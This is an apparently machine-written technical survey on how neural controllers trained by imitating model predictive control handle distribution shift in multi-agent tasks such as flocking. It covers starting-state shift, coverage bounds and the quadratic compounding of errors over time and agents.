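# Robustness of learned multi-agent controllers to distribution shift from their expert

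## Replacing an expert controller with a learned one

A multi-agent controller sets the motion of a group of robots, drones or simulated animals that share a space and a task. Engineers often have a good controller that is too slow to run on the machines, or that needs more information than any one machine can gather. They can run this controller, the expert, offline, record what it does and train a neural network, the learner, to imitate it. The learner is fast, but its training data contain only the states (arrangements of positions and velocities) that the expert passed through, and it will encounter others in use. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it encounters later. A learned controller is robust to such a shift if it still does its job.

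Most of the examples come from three tasks. In flocking, agents gather into a group that moves together without collisions. In V-formation, the group must also form a V, as geese do. In multi-agent pathfinding, each agent has its own destination, usually on a grid, and no two agents may occupy the same cell at once. Flocking has the shortest equations, so the definitions below use it.

### The group and where its controller runs

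Take $N$ agents in a plane. Agent $i$ has a position $p_i$ and a velocity $v_i$, and a controller chooses its acceleration $a_i$. Roy, Mehmood and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Flocking*, move the agents by

$$p_i(k+1) = p_i(k) + dt\, v_i(k), \qquad v_i(k+1) = v_i(k) + dt\, a_i(k),$$

where $k$ counts time steps, $dt$ is the length of a step, and speed and acceleration each have an upper limit. The joint state lists every position and velocity, which makes $4N$ numbers, and the joint action has $2N$. Thirty agents therefore have a state of 120 numbers and an action of 60. Grosu, Lukina and colleagues (2020), in *V-Formation as Model Predictive Control*, describe a flock of birds in nearly the same way, with an extra displacement term for outside disturbances.

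A centralized controller takes in the joint state of all the agents and returns their joint action. The group can then be treated as a single system, so standard design methods apply. But every agent has to send its measurements to one place and wait for an answer. *Synthesizing Decentralized Controllers with Graph Neural Networks and Imitation Learning* (Gama, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that the delays grow with the size of the team, which limits this approach to small teams. The central computer is also a single point of failure, a weakness that *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists alongside the growing demand for sensing and computation.

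A distributed controller runs separately on each agent and uses only local observation, which is what the agent can sense or receive from nearby agents. In the model of Gama and colleagues, each agent has access to its own current state, its neighbours' states from one step earlier, their neighbours' states from two steps earlier, and so on. Two agents can therefore have different information about the group and choose conflicting actions even when they share a goal. Finding the best distributed controller is intractable even for some linear systems whose best centralized controller is simple. Engineers can get around this difficulty through imitation. They design a centralized controller, then train a network to reproduce its actions using only local observation.

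### One step of model predictive control

The expert is typically model predictive control (MPC). It needs a model that predicts how the group will move, a cost that scores predicted states, a prediction horizon of $H$ steps over which to look ahead, and constraints that the plan must respect. At control step $k$ a centralized MPC solves

$$\min_{a(k),\dots,a(k+H-1)} \; \sum_{h=1}^{H} J\big(p(k+h)\big) + \lambda \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \|a(k+h)\|^2$$

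subject to the equations of motion and the limits on speed and acceleration. Here $p$ and $a$ without an index collect the positions and accelerations of all agents, and their future values are predictions made at step $k$. The weight $\lambda$ penalizes hard acceleration.

For basic flocking, Roy and colleagues build $J$ from the average squared distance between all pairs of agents, which pulls the flock together, and a sum of inverse squared distances between close pairs, which pushes it apart. The flock settles where the two balance. Agents could still collide on the way, so they also require every pair to stay at least a distance $d_{min}$ apart, which gives $N(N-1)/2$ constraints. In practice, they replace these constraints with a heavily weighted penalty on any violation. In the V-formation problem, the cost is zero in a perfect V and depends on how much other birds block each bird's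 view, how much the birds' velocities differ, and how much lift each bird gets from the air behind the wingtips of the birds ahead.

The solver returns $H$ joint accelerations. The agents carry out the first, and the controller discards the rest. At the next control step, the controller measures the new state and solves the problem again. This lets it correct for errors in the prediction on which the discarded accelerations were based. The expert is therefore a function from joint states to joint accelerations. This matters for imitation because anyone with the model and enough time can evaluate the function in any state, even though it has no known formula.

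The main difficulty is solving time. The optimization has $2NH$ unknowns. With a prediction horizon of ten steps, thirty agents mean 600 unknowns and 435 pairs to keep apart, while sixty agents mean 1,200 unknowns and 1,770 pairs. How steeply solving time rises depends on the problem and the solver. For networks of energy hubs, *Distributed Multi-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Network of Energy Hubs* (2023) reports that it rises exponentially under central control because each new hub enlarges the single optimization. Distributed MPC gives each agent a smaller problem over its own neighbours, but the agent has to guess what those neighbours will do. Roy and colleagues assume that the neighbours will not accelerate during the prediction horizon. Each agent also still has to solve an optimization at every control step.

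Engineers can also solve the problem in advance and store the answers in a table. Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, note that such tables grow exponentially with the length of the horizon and soon exceed the memory of an onboard computer. A network replaces both the solver and the table with one function evaluation, which is often several orders of magnitude faster than solving. However, a well-designed MPC guarantees that it will respect its constraints, that the system will be stable, and that if an admissible plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step (recursive feasibility). A network that approximates the MPC has none of these guarantees unless its designers build them back in.

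### Behaviour cloning with a shared network

The simplest way to train the network is behaviour cloning: supervised learning of the expert's action from recorded states and actions, with no further interaction. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, states the aim as finding parameters $\theta$ that minimize the expected loss over the state–action pairs the expert generates. Nobody can compute that expectation exactly, so training minimizes an average over a finite set of recordings. For continuous actions such as accelerations the usual loss is squared error. If all $N$ agents run the same network $\pi_\theta$, the quantity to minimize is

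$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| \pi_\theta(o_i^{(m)}) - a_i^{(m)} \big\|^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of recorded joint states, $o_i^{(m)}$ is what agent $i$ can observe locally in the $m$-th of them, and $a_i^{(m)}$ is the acceleration that the expert gave it there. The loss in *Learning Decentralized Swarms Using Rotation Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025) has the same average over agents.

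The inner sum is specific to the multi-agent case, where one joint state yields $N$ training examples, one per agent, each with its own input and target. In *Neural Flocking*, the input is an agent's position and velocity together with those of its five nearest neighbours, 24 numbers in all, and the target is the agent's two-number acceleration from the centralized MPC. A run of 1,000 time steps with thirty agents can therefore yield up to 30,000 examples. Roy and colleagues pool the examples from all the agents, train a single network on them and put a copy on each agent.

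The pooling makes the data look more varied than they are. The 100 demonstrations in *Neural Flocking* can supply up to three million pairs, but they start from only 100 states in a 120-dimensional space. Many of the pairs are also similar, because neighbouring agents observe much the same surroundings and consecutive instants barely differ.

Sharing does have the advantage that nothing in the network depends on $N$, so it can be copied onto a larger team than the expert could handle. Gama and colleagues make this a central argument for imitation, because the network can be trained on small teams, where computing the expert's actions is feasible, and then deployed on large ones.

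The method is much older than its use on swarms. In the late 1980s, Pomerleau trained the network in *ALVINN* on 1,200 simulated road images to steer a modified van. He warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the centre of the road after a mistake. A later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, replaced the simulated roads with a few minutes of human driving, and the problem arose in practice because a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates a recovery. In *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, Bain and Sammut (2001) described early clones of skilled human operators as brittle and hard to understand.

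Learned swarm controllers came later. In the same year as *Neural Flocking*, *Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation* (2019) used a vision-based network to replace a flocking algorithm that needs every drone to share its position. Gama and colleagues used graph neural networks, in which information passes only along the communication links between agents. More recently, *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026) used imitation of an expert to help train a controller that lets damaged drone swarms recover.

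### Two measures of error

Pomerleau's warning concerns a gap between two quantities that are easy to confuse. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give both a formal definition. Let $x^*_t$ and $a^*_t$ be the joint state and joint action at step $t$ of a run under the expert, and let $\hat\pi(x)$ be the joint action that the learner's $N$ copies produce in joint state $x$. Over a run of $T$ steps (the horizon, which is usually much longer than the prediction horizon of the MPC), the on-expert error is

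$$E_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| \hat\pi(x^*_t) - a^*_t \big\|^2 \right].$$

This formula includes only states that the expert reached. Behaviour cloning minimizes an estimate of this quantity. A held-out test set measures it too, since its recordings also come from the expert.

The closed-loop error depends on a rollout, a run in which a controller's own actions determine the states it meets next. Start the expert and the learner from the same state, let each steer its own copy of the group, and compare them step by step:

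$$E_{\text{cl}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big\{1,\; \|\hat x_t - x^*_t\|^2 + \|\hat a_t - a^*_t\|^2 \big\} \right],$$

with hats for the learner's rollout. The cap at 1 keeps a rare runaway from dominating the average. Zhang and colleagues use sums over the $T$ steps where these formulas have averages, which leaves the ratio between the two errors unchanged.

Closed-loop error can also mean a difference in cost. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines it as the expected cost of the learner's rollout minus that of the expert's. This is often the more sensible measure for a flock. A learned controller might gather the flock ten metres east of where the expert would have, but keep it just as compact and safe. Comparing states counts this as a large error, while comparing costs does not if the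 cost depends only on the distances between agents. If the learner's states and actions stay close to the expert's, the costs also stay close, provided the cost has no sudden jumps.

A small on-expert error does not guarantee a small closed-loop error. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) starts from the common complaint that a policy does well on held-out data but badly in use. In compounding error, closed-loop error exceeds on-expert error by a factor that grows with the horizon, exponentially in some systems.

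### Three kinds of shift

In statistics, covariate shift means that the inputs come from a new distribution but the right answer to each input stays the same. In imitation, this means that the group is in different states from those in the data, but the expert's action in any given state has not changed. Papers on imitation use the term for problems with different causes. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies recordings that cover the wrong mix of states, for instance because a sensor records more often in some rooms than in others, and sets aside changed dynamics and noisy experts as separate problems. For learned swarms, it helps to distinguish three kinds of shift.

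Starting-state shift occurs when deployment begins from states unlike those at the start of the demonstrations. In *Neural Flocking*, the initial positions come from a square 30 units wide and both components of each initial velocity lie between 0 and 1, so no agent starts out moving left or down. If an operator released the flock as two halves flying straight at each other, even the expert would pass through states that are missing from the data, and the learner would face an unfamiliar observation at the first step, before it has made any mistake.

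Policy-induced shift can begin from an ordinary starting state. Suppose an agent at the edge of the flock turns inwards a little late. The expert would have closed the gap, so no demonstration has a gap this wide. The late agent may now have different nearest neighbours, the agents near it have an empty space where another agent would normally be, and all of them choose their next accelerations from these unfamiliar inputs. Spencer and colleagues trace the shift to this feedback from a learner's decisions to its later inputs. Starting-state shift can occur without this feedback. Suppose a learner matches the expert exactly on every state the expert can reach from the training starts. With no outside disturbance, it would follow the expert's path from any of those starts and never produce a policy-induced shift, but it could still fail from an unfamiliar start.

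Shift can also come from changed conditions, such as more agents, a different vehicle, wind or a shorter radio range. *Complex-Valued GNNs for Distributed Basis-Invariant Control of Planar Systems* (2026) includes a test with a reduced communication radius. If the network trained on the thirty-agent flock controls a hundred agents, its input is still 24 numbers, which may all be similar to those seen in training. But the expert uses every pair in the flock, so the seventy additional agents out of view may change the acceleration it computes for an agent whose five neighbours have not moved. The correct output for the same local input then differs, so this is no longer covariate shift in the strict sense.

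New dynamics can be even worse. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, consider an expert whose states in the new environment never occur in the old one. Even unlimited demonstrations from the old environment then don't determine what the expert would do in the new one, because many policies fit all the data but disagree in the new states. A flock trained in still air and released in a strong crosswind could have this problem, and more demonstrations in still air would not help. Starting-state shift is easier to address in this respect, because the expert can be run from more starting states if there is time.

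## Starting states the training set does not cover

Engineers usually draw the starting states for demonstrations at random from a range they consider typical. A test can then use two kinds of starting state that are missing from the training set, either a new draw from the same distribution or a state outside the range, which that distribution could never produce. In *Neural Flocking*, for instance, no agent starts out moving left in training, so a flock that begins by drifting left is outside the range.

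A learner that succeeds on a large random sample of new starting states will succeed about as often on further states drawn from the same distribution, but its success rate may be different on states drawn from another distribution. Tests of imitation often use only new draws from the training distribution. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, argue that benchmarks often vary too little between training and evaluation. They offer a maze environment in which researchers can choose the start and goal positions and verify that the training and test settings differ.

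### Neural Flocking and its 396,140 test runs

Roy and colleagues tested new draws of starting states unusually thoroughly in the 2020 version of *Neural Flocking*. The training flocks have fifteen agents, instead of thirty in the earlier version, and each agent observes its fourteen nearest neighbours instead of five. Each agent therefore observes every other agent in the training flock, so the network's 60 inputs contain the complete joint state. The network has to work from partial information only when it runs on a larger flock.

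The expert is again a centralized MPC with the basic flocking cost, here with a weight of 2,000 on the inverse-distance term. A lone pair would settle about 6.7 units apart, where the two terms are equal. Roy and colleagues tried adding a separate penalty on agents that came within 1.5 units of each other, but it made the optimization hard to solve, and collisions occurred. They instead relied on the inverse-distance term to prevent collisions and excluded starts in which two agents were already too close to avoid each other.

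The 200 runs of 1,000 steps yield 3 million training pairs. The controller chooses new accelerations only at every third step, so these pairs come from about 67,000 MPC solutions, which take an average of 1,209 ms each, or roughly 22 hours in total. The trained network, with five hidden layers of 84 neurons, takes 1.6 ms. If that is the time for one agent and a single processor runs all fifteen copies in turn, the flock takes 24 ms, about one-fiftieth of the expert's time. Distributed MPC takes 58 ms per agent.

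On 100 new draws with fifteen agents, the network formed a flock every time, without collisions. Its flocks ended up 14.1 units across on average, compared with 13.8 under the expert, and the agents' velocities matched slightly less closely. Roy and colleagues then tested the same network on larger flocks, counting a run as a success if the cost fell to 150 or below and stayed there.

| Agents | Successes in 100 runs | Average time to form a flock (runs last 100) | Collisions per time step | Success rate estimated from 396,140 runs |
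|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 52 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 97 | 59 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 94 | 64 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 92 | 72 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 35 | 86 | 84 | 0.008 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 81 | 95 | 0.019 | 0.80 |

The decline to 81% has several possible causes. With forty agents, each observes only 14 of the 39 others. The starting square stays the same size, so the agents also begin 2.7 times as densely packed as in training. Some of the 19 failures may also be flocks that would have converged given more time, since the average time to converge had risen to 95 of the 100 time units available.

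The last column comes from statistical model checking, a way to estimate the probability that a system meets a requirement by simulating it many times from random starts. For the estimate to lie within a margin $m$ of the true probability, except with a small probability $q$, Roy and colleagues use

$$N_{\text{runs}} = \frac{4\ln(2/q)}{m^2}$$

runs. With $m = 0.01$ and $q = 0.0001$ this gives 396,140, and they ran that many for each flock size. The estimates agree closely with the 100-run results and carry a guarantee that those lack.

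The guarantee concerns the average over the starts that the training distribution produces. Even within that range it leaves room for a bad minority: a true success rate of 98% would be compatible with the estimate of 0.99, and an operator who always launches from the same formation could be unlucky enough to have picked one of the 2%. Outside the range it certifies nothing, and with 60 coordinates the range is very easy to leave. Suppose deployment widens every coordinate's range by 10%, so that the starting square is 33 units wide instead of 30. The share of the new starts that lie wholly inside the old range is

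$$\left(\frac{1}{1.1}\right)^{60} \approx 0.0033,$$

or about 0.3%. As far as the statistics go, the learner's success rate from the widened starts could be anything from about 0.3% to 100%.

A typical start from the widened range, though, has only five or six of its 60 coordinates outside the old limits, and none of them far outside. A flock is unlikely to break up because one agent began a metre outside the square. Justifying this expectation requires knowing how quickly the expert's and the learner's actions change with the state.

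### How action error grows with distance from the data

The Lipschitz constant of a controller is an upper limit on that rate. If it is $L$, then two states a distance $r$ apart receive actions that differ by at most $Lr$. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert and $\hat\pi$ for the learner, both as functions of the state, and let their constants be $L_E$ and $L_L$. Take any state $x$, and let $x_i$ be the nearest training state, at distance $r$. Going from the expert's action at $x$ to the learner's action at $x$ by way of $x_i$ gives

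$$\|\pi^*(x) - \hat\pi(x)\| \le \underbrace{\|\pi^*(x) - \pi^*(x_i)\|}_{\le\, L_E r} + \underbrace{\|\pi^*(x_i) - \hat\pi(x_i)\|}_{\le\, \epsilon_D} + \underbrace{\|\hat\pi(x_i) - \hat\pi(x)\|}_{\le\, L_L r},$$

where $\epsilon_D$ is the fitting error, the learner's largest error on any training state. The action error at $x$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_D + (L_E + L_L)\,r$. It makes no difference whether $x$ is a new draw or lies outside the range. Only its distance from the data counts.

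Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, run this calculation backwards. They begin with the largest action error $\epsilon$ they are willing to accept and solve for the distance:

$$\delta = \frac{\epsilon - \epsilon_D}{L_E + L_L}.$$

If every state in the operating region has a training state within $\delta$, the network's action differs from the original MPC's by at most $\epsilon$. The network then acts like the MPC with a small disturbance added to its commands. If the MPC is designed to withstand disturbances up to $\epsilon$, its guarantees of stability and recursive feasibility also hold for the network. Earlier methods trained the network and then checked whether its error was small enough.

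The guarantee requires a lot of data, because halving the distance between neighbouring points in $n$ dimensions takes about $2^n$ times as many points. Alsmeier and colleagues try to reduce the amount needed by training the network to match the slope of the expert's control law as well as its value. On a simulated pendulum, this cut the fitting error from 3.2 to 1.8 and the network's Lipschitz constant from 384 to 208. But even the better network would need a training state within about 0.005 of every state to keep its torque error within 1 newton-metre of the fitting error. Covering the pendulum's two-dimensional state range that finely takes at least 340,000 points, and they trained on 350. Both networks swung the pendulum up but broke a state constraint that the guarantee would have protected, for 47% of the run with ordinary training and 40% with slope matching.

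In a follow-up, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) collected all the data the theory requires for a network controlling a simulated chemical reactor whose state is four concentrations. They allowed an action error of up to 0.05, a tenth of the input range, and limited the network's Lipschitz constant during training. The required spacing was 0.006, so covering the operating region took 6,417,883 MPC solutions. Over 16,000 control steps from 100 starts that were not in the data, the network respected every constraint, and its largest error was 0.00086, almost sixty times smaller than the guaranteed limit. The bound's worst case is evidently far from how a well-fitted network behaves on a smooth problem, and this inflates the data requirement.

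### Experts that jump between solutions

The bound holds only if both controllers have finite Lipschitz constants. Standard networks always do, but nonlinear MPC is not guaranteed to in general, so Alsmeier and colleagues had to assume it in 2025.

When two agents fly straight at each other, each has to swerve, and the better side depends on a tiny sideways offset between their paths. Two joint states that differ by a millimetre, one on each side of perfect symmetry, can receive opposite accelerations. The ratio of the change in action to the change in state then has no upper limit, and no spacing of the training data is fine enough. Because the learner's output changes continuously, it must also pass through "fly straight on" between "swerve left" and "swerve right", and flying straight on ends in a collision.

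*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018) points out that control theorists have long known about such jumps, but people who train networks on optimal controls have underrated them. Under suitable assumptions, the expert's control law consists of smooth pieces with jumps between them. The 2026 version of the coverage bound therefore needs a Lipschitz constant only within each piece, but the nearby training state must lie in the same piece as the state in question. Dense coverage alone doesn't ensure this because the pieces can have any shape. Alsmeier and colleagues leave the final choice of spacing to tuning.

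An expert can also give two different answers in the same state, for example because its solver started from a different guess. A network trained on squared error then learns the average of the two. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (2025) shows this with a toy problem in which the best action in state $x$ is either $x$ or $-x$. The cloned network outputs roughly 0 everywhere, which matches neither action.

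Averaging an expert's different solutions can make a learned controller fail. In *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC*, Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues (2025) imitated an MPC that moves a seven-jointed robot arm to a target, which the arm can often reach in several ways. From 8,750 random starts and goals in simulation, the MPC reached the target in 93% of cases and a network trained on squared error in 10%. A diffusion model, which learns the whole distribution of the expert's solutions and samples one of them, reached it in about 96%. It could outperform the MPC because the training data left out the cases where the solver had got stuck. The training starts already spanned the arm's full range of joint positions, and the data contained 55.5 million MPC predictions. So when a learner fails from a random start, missing starts are only one possible cause. If the cause is averaging, more demonstrations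 of the same kind will not help.

### Three million samples in sixty dimensions

For a flock, even a perfectly smooth expert leaves the problem of dimension. A grid with $k$ values per input has $k^{60}$ points when there are 60 inputs. The 3 million samples in *Neural Flocking* correspond to

$$k = 3{,}000{,}000^{1/60} \approx 1.28,$$

which is less than one low and one high value for each input. A grid with just those two values would have $2^{60}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$, points. At 1.2 seconds per solution the expert would need some 44 billion years to label them. The spacing in the reactor study amounts to about 66 steps across each concentration's range, and in 60 dimensions that would mean more than $10^{100}$ points.

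New draws are not close to the training data either. With every coordinate rescaled to run from 0 to 1, two random starts are about 3.2 apart on average, and by a rough calculation the nearest of the 200 training starts is still about 2.5 from a new draw. The learner nevertheless formed a flock from 99% of new draws. Closeness to a training start cannot explain this, so the learner must be relying on some regularity in the problem that the Lipschitz bound does not account for. This result is also the best reason to doubt that 60 inputs mean 60 dimensions of different cases.

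### Why the real problem is smaller

A working expert typically visits only a small part of the state space. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, argue this for a model predictive controller that doses insulin in type 1 diabetes, where limits on the actuators and disturbances keep most conceivable states out of reach. They simulated 4.5 million days of treatment for 100 virtual patients, with varied meals and exercise, and obtained about 1.3 billion samples. Their algorithm keeps a sample only if nothing similar is already in the training set. Once it rejects nearly every new sample, further simulation adds little.

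In the last 50 simulations, the algorithm rejected 98% of samples at the coarsest resolution and 76% at the finest. So at the finest resolution, about a quarter of the states still counted as new after more than a billion samples, even though the controller has only eight inputs. The measure of similarity can also include the expert's action, so that the algorithm keeps more samples where a small change of state alters the dose a lot. At the coarsest resolution, this reduced the largest mismatch between a state's correct dose and that of its nearest stored neighbour from 303 to 6.5, while the dataset grew from 11.7 to 21.8 million samples. This is a sensible way to add data where the control law is steep. But a saturated dataset covers only the kinds of day that the simulator can produce, so it has the same limit as the flocking statistics.

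Flocks benefit from the same effect, but mostly late in a run. The MPC draws scattered agents together and aligns them, so very different starts lead to similar flocks, and the training data include many examples of nearly formed flocks. There are only 200 starts, however, and by design they are spread across all 60 dimensions of their range.

Relative coordinates remove some of these cases. The basic flocking cost depends only on distances between agents, so moving the whole flock leaves the expert's accelerations unchanged. If the network receives neighbours' positions relative to the agent's own, its inputs don't change either, even when the flock is released outside the training square. Relative velocities similarly remove the effect of a common drift, at least until agents reach their speed limit. The leftward-drifting flock, which is outside the training range for a network that receives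 raw velocities, would then be within it. Two half-flocks flying at each other at full speed would still be outside the range, because their relative velocities are larger than any in the training starts. With fixed obstacles or a target, the network also needs their relative positions, because the expert's action then depends on where the flock is.

The order in which the neighbours appear is also redundant. The expert treats all agents alike, so exchanging two neighbours does not change the right action. Suppose each neighbour has four relative coordinates with two grid values each, which gives 16 possibilities. Fourteen neighbours in a fixed order have $16^{14} \approx 7 \times 10^{16}$ arrangements. If order does not matter, only about 78 million remain, which is within a factor of 26 of the size of the dataset. With three values per coordinate, however, the number is back above $10^{16}$,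 so ignoring order brings the count near the size of the dataset only at the coarsest resolution.

Sorting neighbours by distance is the simplest way to remove the ordering, but it can make the input jump when the flock has hardly moved. If two neighbours at nearly the same distance swap ranks, their entries in the input swap too.

### Tests from unfamiliar starts

Agunloye, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024) are more encouraging. They state in the introduction to *Learning to Imitate Spatial Organization in Multi-robot Systems* that learner robots perform similarly to the experts in every scenario, even from unforeseen starting states. Three simulated drones on a grid of ten by ten cells either gather, find a home position, or explore while keeping away from inactive drones. The learner is trained by adversarial imitation, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the learner's runs from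 the expert's, and the learner is rewarded when the network mistakes its runs for the expert's. Unlike behaviour cloning, this lets the learner practise in the environment, here for 10,000 episodes.

The results section is more cautious than the introduction. Over 200 episodes from random unforeseen starts, the learners did not fully reproduce the experts' behaviour. The gap was widest in obstacle avoidance, where the experts passed the inactive drones safely but the learners did so only some of the time. Agunloye and colleagues attribute the learners' shortfall to the unfamiliar starts and conclude that predicting how such controllers behave in unforeseen states needs more research. The study also compares its method with behaviour cloning, but only from starts that appear in the demonstrations. All the starts are on the same small grid of a hundred cells, where three drones have fewer than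 a million possible arrangements, so "unforeseen" here seems to mean a new draw from the same range rather than a start outside it.

More recent multi-agent work has not filled this gap. *RSC* (2026), a controller for drones that fly in a rigid formation, learns by imitation, but its starting states put each drone within 5 metres of its proper place. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) tests agents that have to spread out over a set of landmarks, starting them either in a mirror image of the training arrangement or across a wider area. A network with the problem's symmetries built in earned the highest reward in both settings. Its agents learned by reinforcement, so the result supports removing redundant cases but doesn't show how well a controller trained to copy an expert would do.

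Single robots have had much harder tests, which give some idea of what to expect from multi-agent controllers. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark for robot arms that changes one thing at a time, including the arm's starting position. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy that succeeded in 96.75% of standard trials dropped to 60.77% when the arm started elsewhere, but only to 94.92% when the lighting changed. *RoboSeed* cautions that the two kinds of change may not be equally severe, but a drop of 36 points is large. Such a drop isn't inevitable, since *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success under changed arm positions after training on the benchmark's official demonstrations. However, the same policy reached only 58.4% when the objects were rearranged. In a flock, the other agents correspond to these objects, and an unfamiliar start rearranges all of them.

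Policies that perform similarly from familiar starting states can perform very differently from unfamiliar ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), three training methods did about equally well at picking and placing objects when the robot started in a familiar pose. When it started in a pose outside the training distribution, the policy that had only imitated real demonstrations performed much worse. Adding simulated variation to the training data helped, and practice in simulation helped more.

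*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) compares two policies that succeeded about equally often under familiar conditions. One learned from 50 human demonstrations, and the other started from a single demonstration and improved by reinforcement learning. When the test displaced positions from those in training, the second policy did worse, and success fell as the displacement grew. To see whether the network or the data was responsible, the researchers trained the first policy's network on 50 successful runs of the second policy. Under displaced positions, the resulting policy did even worse than the one it had copied. Both datasets contained 50 successful runs, but the human ones covered a wider region of the state space.

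## How small imitation errors build up over time

A learner that starts from a familiar state can still make mistakes that lead it to states missing from its training data, and in a longer run those mistakes can affect more steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the gap between the learner's total performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the number of steps. The argument is simplest when each agent has few possible actions. In pathfinding on a grid, for instance, an agent moves to one of four neighbouring cells or waits, so the learner's action either matches the expert's or is an error.

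### The quadratic bound

Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost under controller $\pi$. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $e$ be the average of $e_t$ over the run. For discrete actions, $e$ is the on-expert error, so behaviour cloning can estimate it and make it small.

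Now start the expert and the learner in the same state, with the same outside disturbances. Until the learner makes its first error, the two runs are identical, so the learner is still in a state that the expert visits. The probability that its first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$. After that, the demonstrations offer no assurance about what it will do. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that are left, while the expert pays nothing. Adding up over all the steps at which the first error could come gives

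$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2 e.$$

The limit on excess cost, $T^2e$, contains $T$ twice because a controller can make an error at any of $T$ steps, and each error can affect all the steps after it. A network that labels 100 unrelated photographs with an error probability of 0.1% makes 0.1 errors on average. A controller with the same error probability over 100 steps can have an excess cost of up to 10, and doubling the length of the run raises this limit to 40. If errors are equally likely at every step, the limit is about half of $T^2e$, because later errors affect fewer steps.

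*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) points out that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) gives an example with three states, which could describe two robots at a doorway wide enough for one. The expert sends one robot through first, and the pair then carries on at no cost. With probability $Te$, the learner sends both at once and they jam. No demonstration contains a jam, so the data don't determine what the learner does next. If it keeps pushing both robots forward, it incurs a cost of 1 per step.

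On the expert's path, the learner can go wrong only at the first step, so its average error is $Te/T = e$. Its expected excess cost is

$$Te \times (T-1) = e\,T(T-1).$$

With 100 steps and $e = 0.1\%$, the robots jam in 10% of runs and lose 99 steps each time. The average loss is 9.9 steps per run, compared with a limit of 10.

Errors can build up this way even when their effects are temporary. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. For 100 items and an error probability of 0.1%, their formula gives 4.7 wrong items on average, as expected if an error inverts every later item until another error inverts them back.

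In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes the same problem in a car-racing game. A car steered by a linear predictor trained to copy a human driver failed three or four times per lap, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not fix it. Overfitting was not the cause, because the predictor's error was nearly the same on held-out images as on the training images. Bagnell also rules out the predictor's simplicity, since a linear predictor was adequate for the task.

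### More agents, more chances of an error

The joint action of a group is wrong if any agent's action is wrong. Suppose each of $N$ agents errs with probability $e$ on the expert's states. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, here $Ne$. If the cost for the whole group is still at most 1 per step, the quadratic bound becomes

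$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le N\,T^2 e.$$

If the group's cost is instead the sum of the agents' costs, each up to 1 per step, the bound grows by another factor of $N$.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, prove the quadratic bound for a group, measuring error on the joint action. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, show that when agents choose independently given the state, the difference between the learner's and the expert's joint action probabilities is at most the sum of the agents' separate differences. They discount future costs by a factor $\gamma$ per step and bound the excess cost by $Ne/(1-\gamma)^2$. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the horizon, so this bound is also quadratic in the horizon, and it is linear in the number of agents, $N$.

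The number of agents matters a good deal even when individual errors are rare. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one in a run is

$$1 - (1-e)^{NT}.$$

If each agent errs independently with probability $e = 0.1\%$ per step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is about 10% for one agent, 78% for fifteen and 98% for forty. For fifteen agents, the union bound gives 150%, which is above 100% and therefore uninformative. For the group to have the same risk as a single agent, each of the fifteen could err only about once in 15,000 decisions.

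Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. All the agents run copies of the same network, and neighbours in a flock observe similar surroundings, so several may go wrong at once. If all fifteen always erred at the same steps, the chance of at least one error would return to 10%. The expected number of individual errors would still be 1.5 per run, but they would occur in fewer runs.

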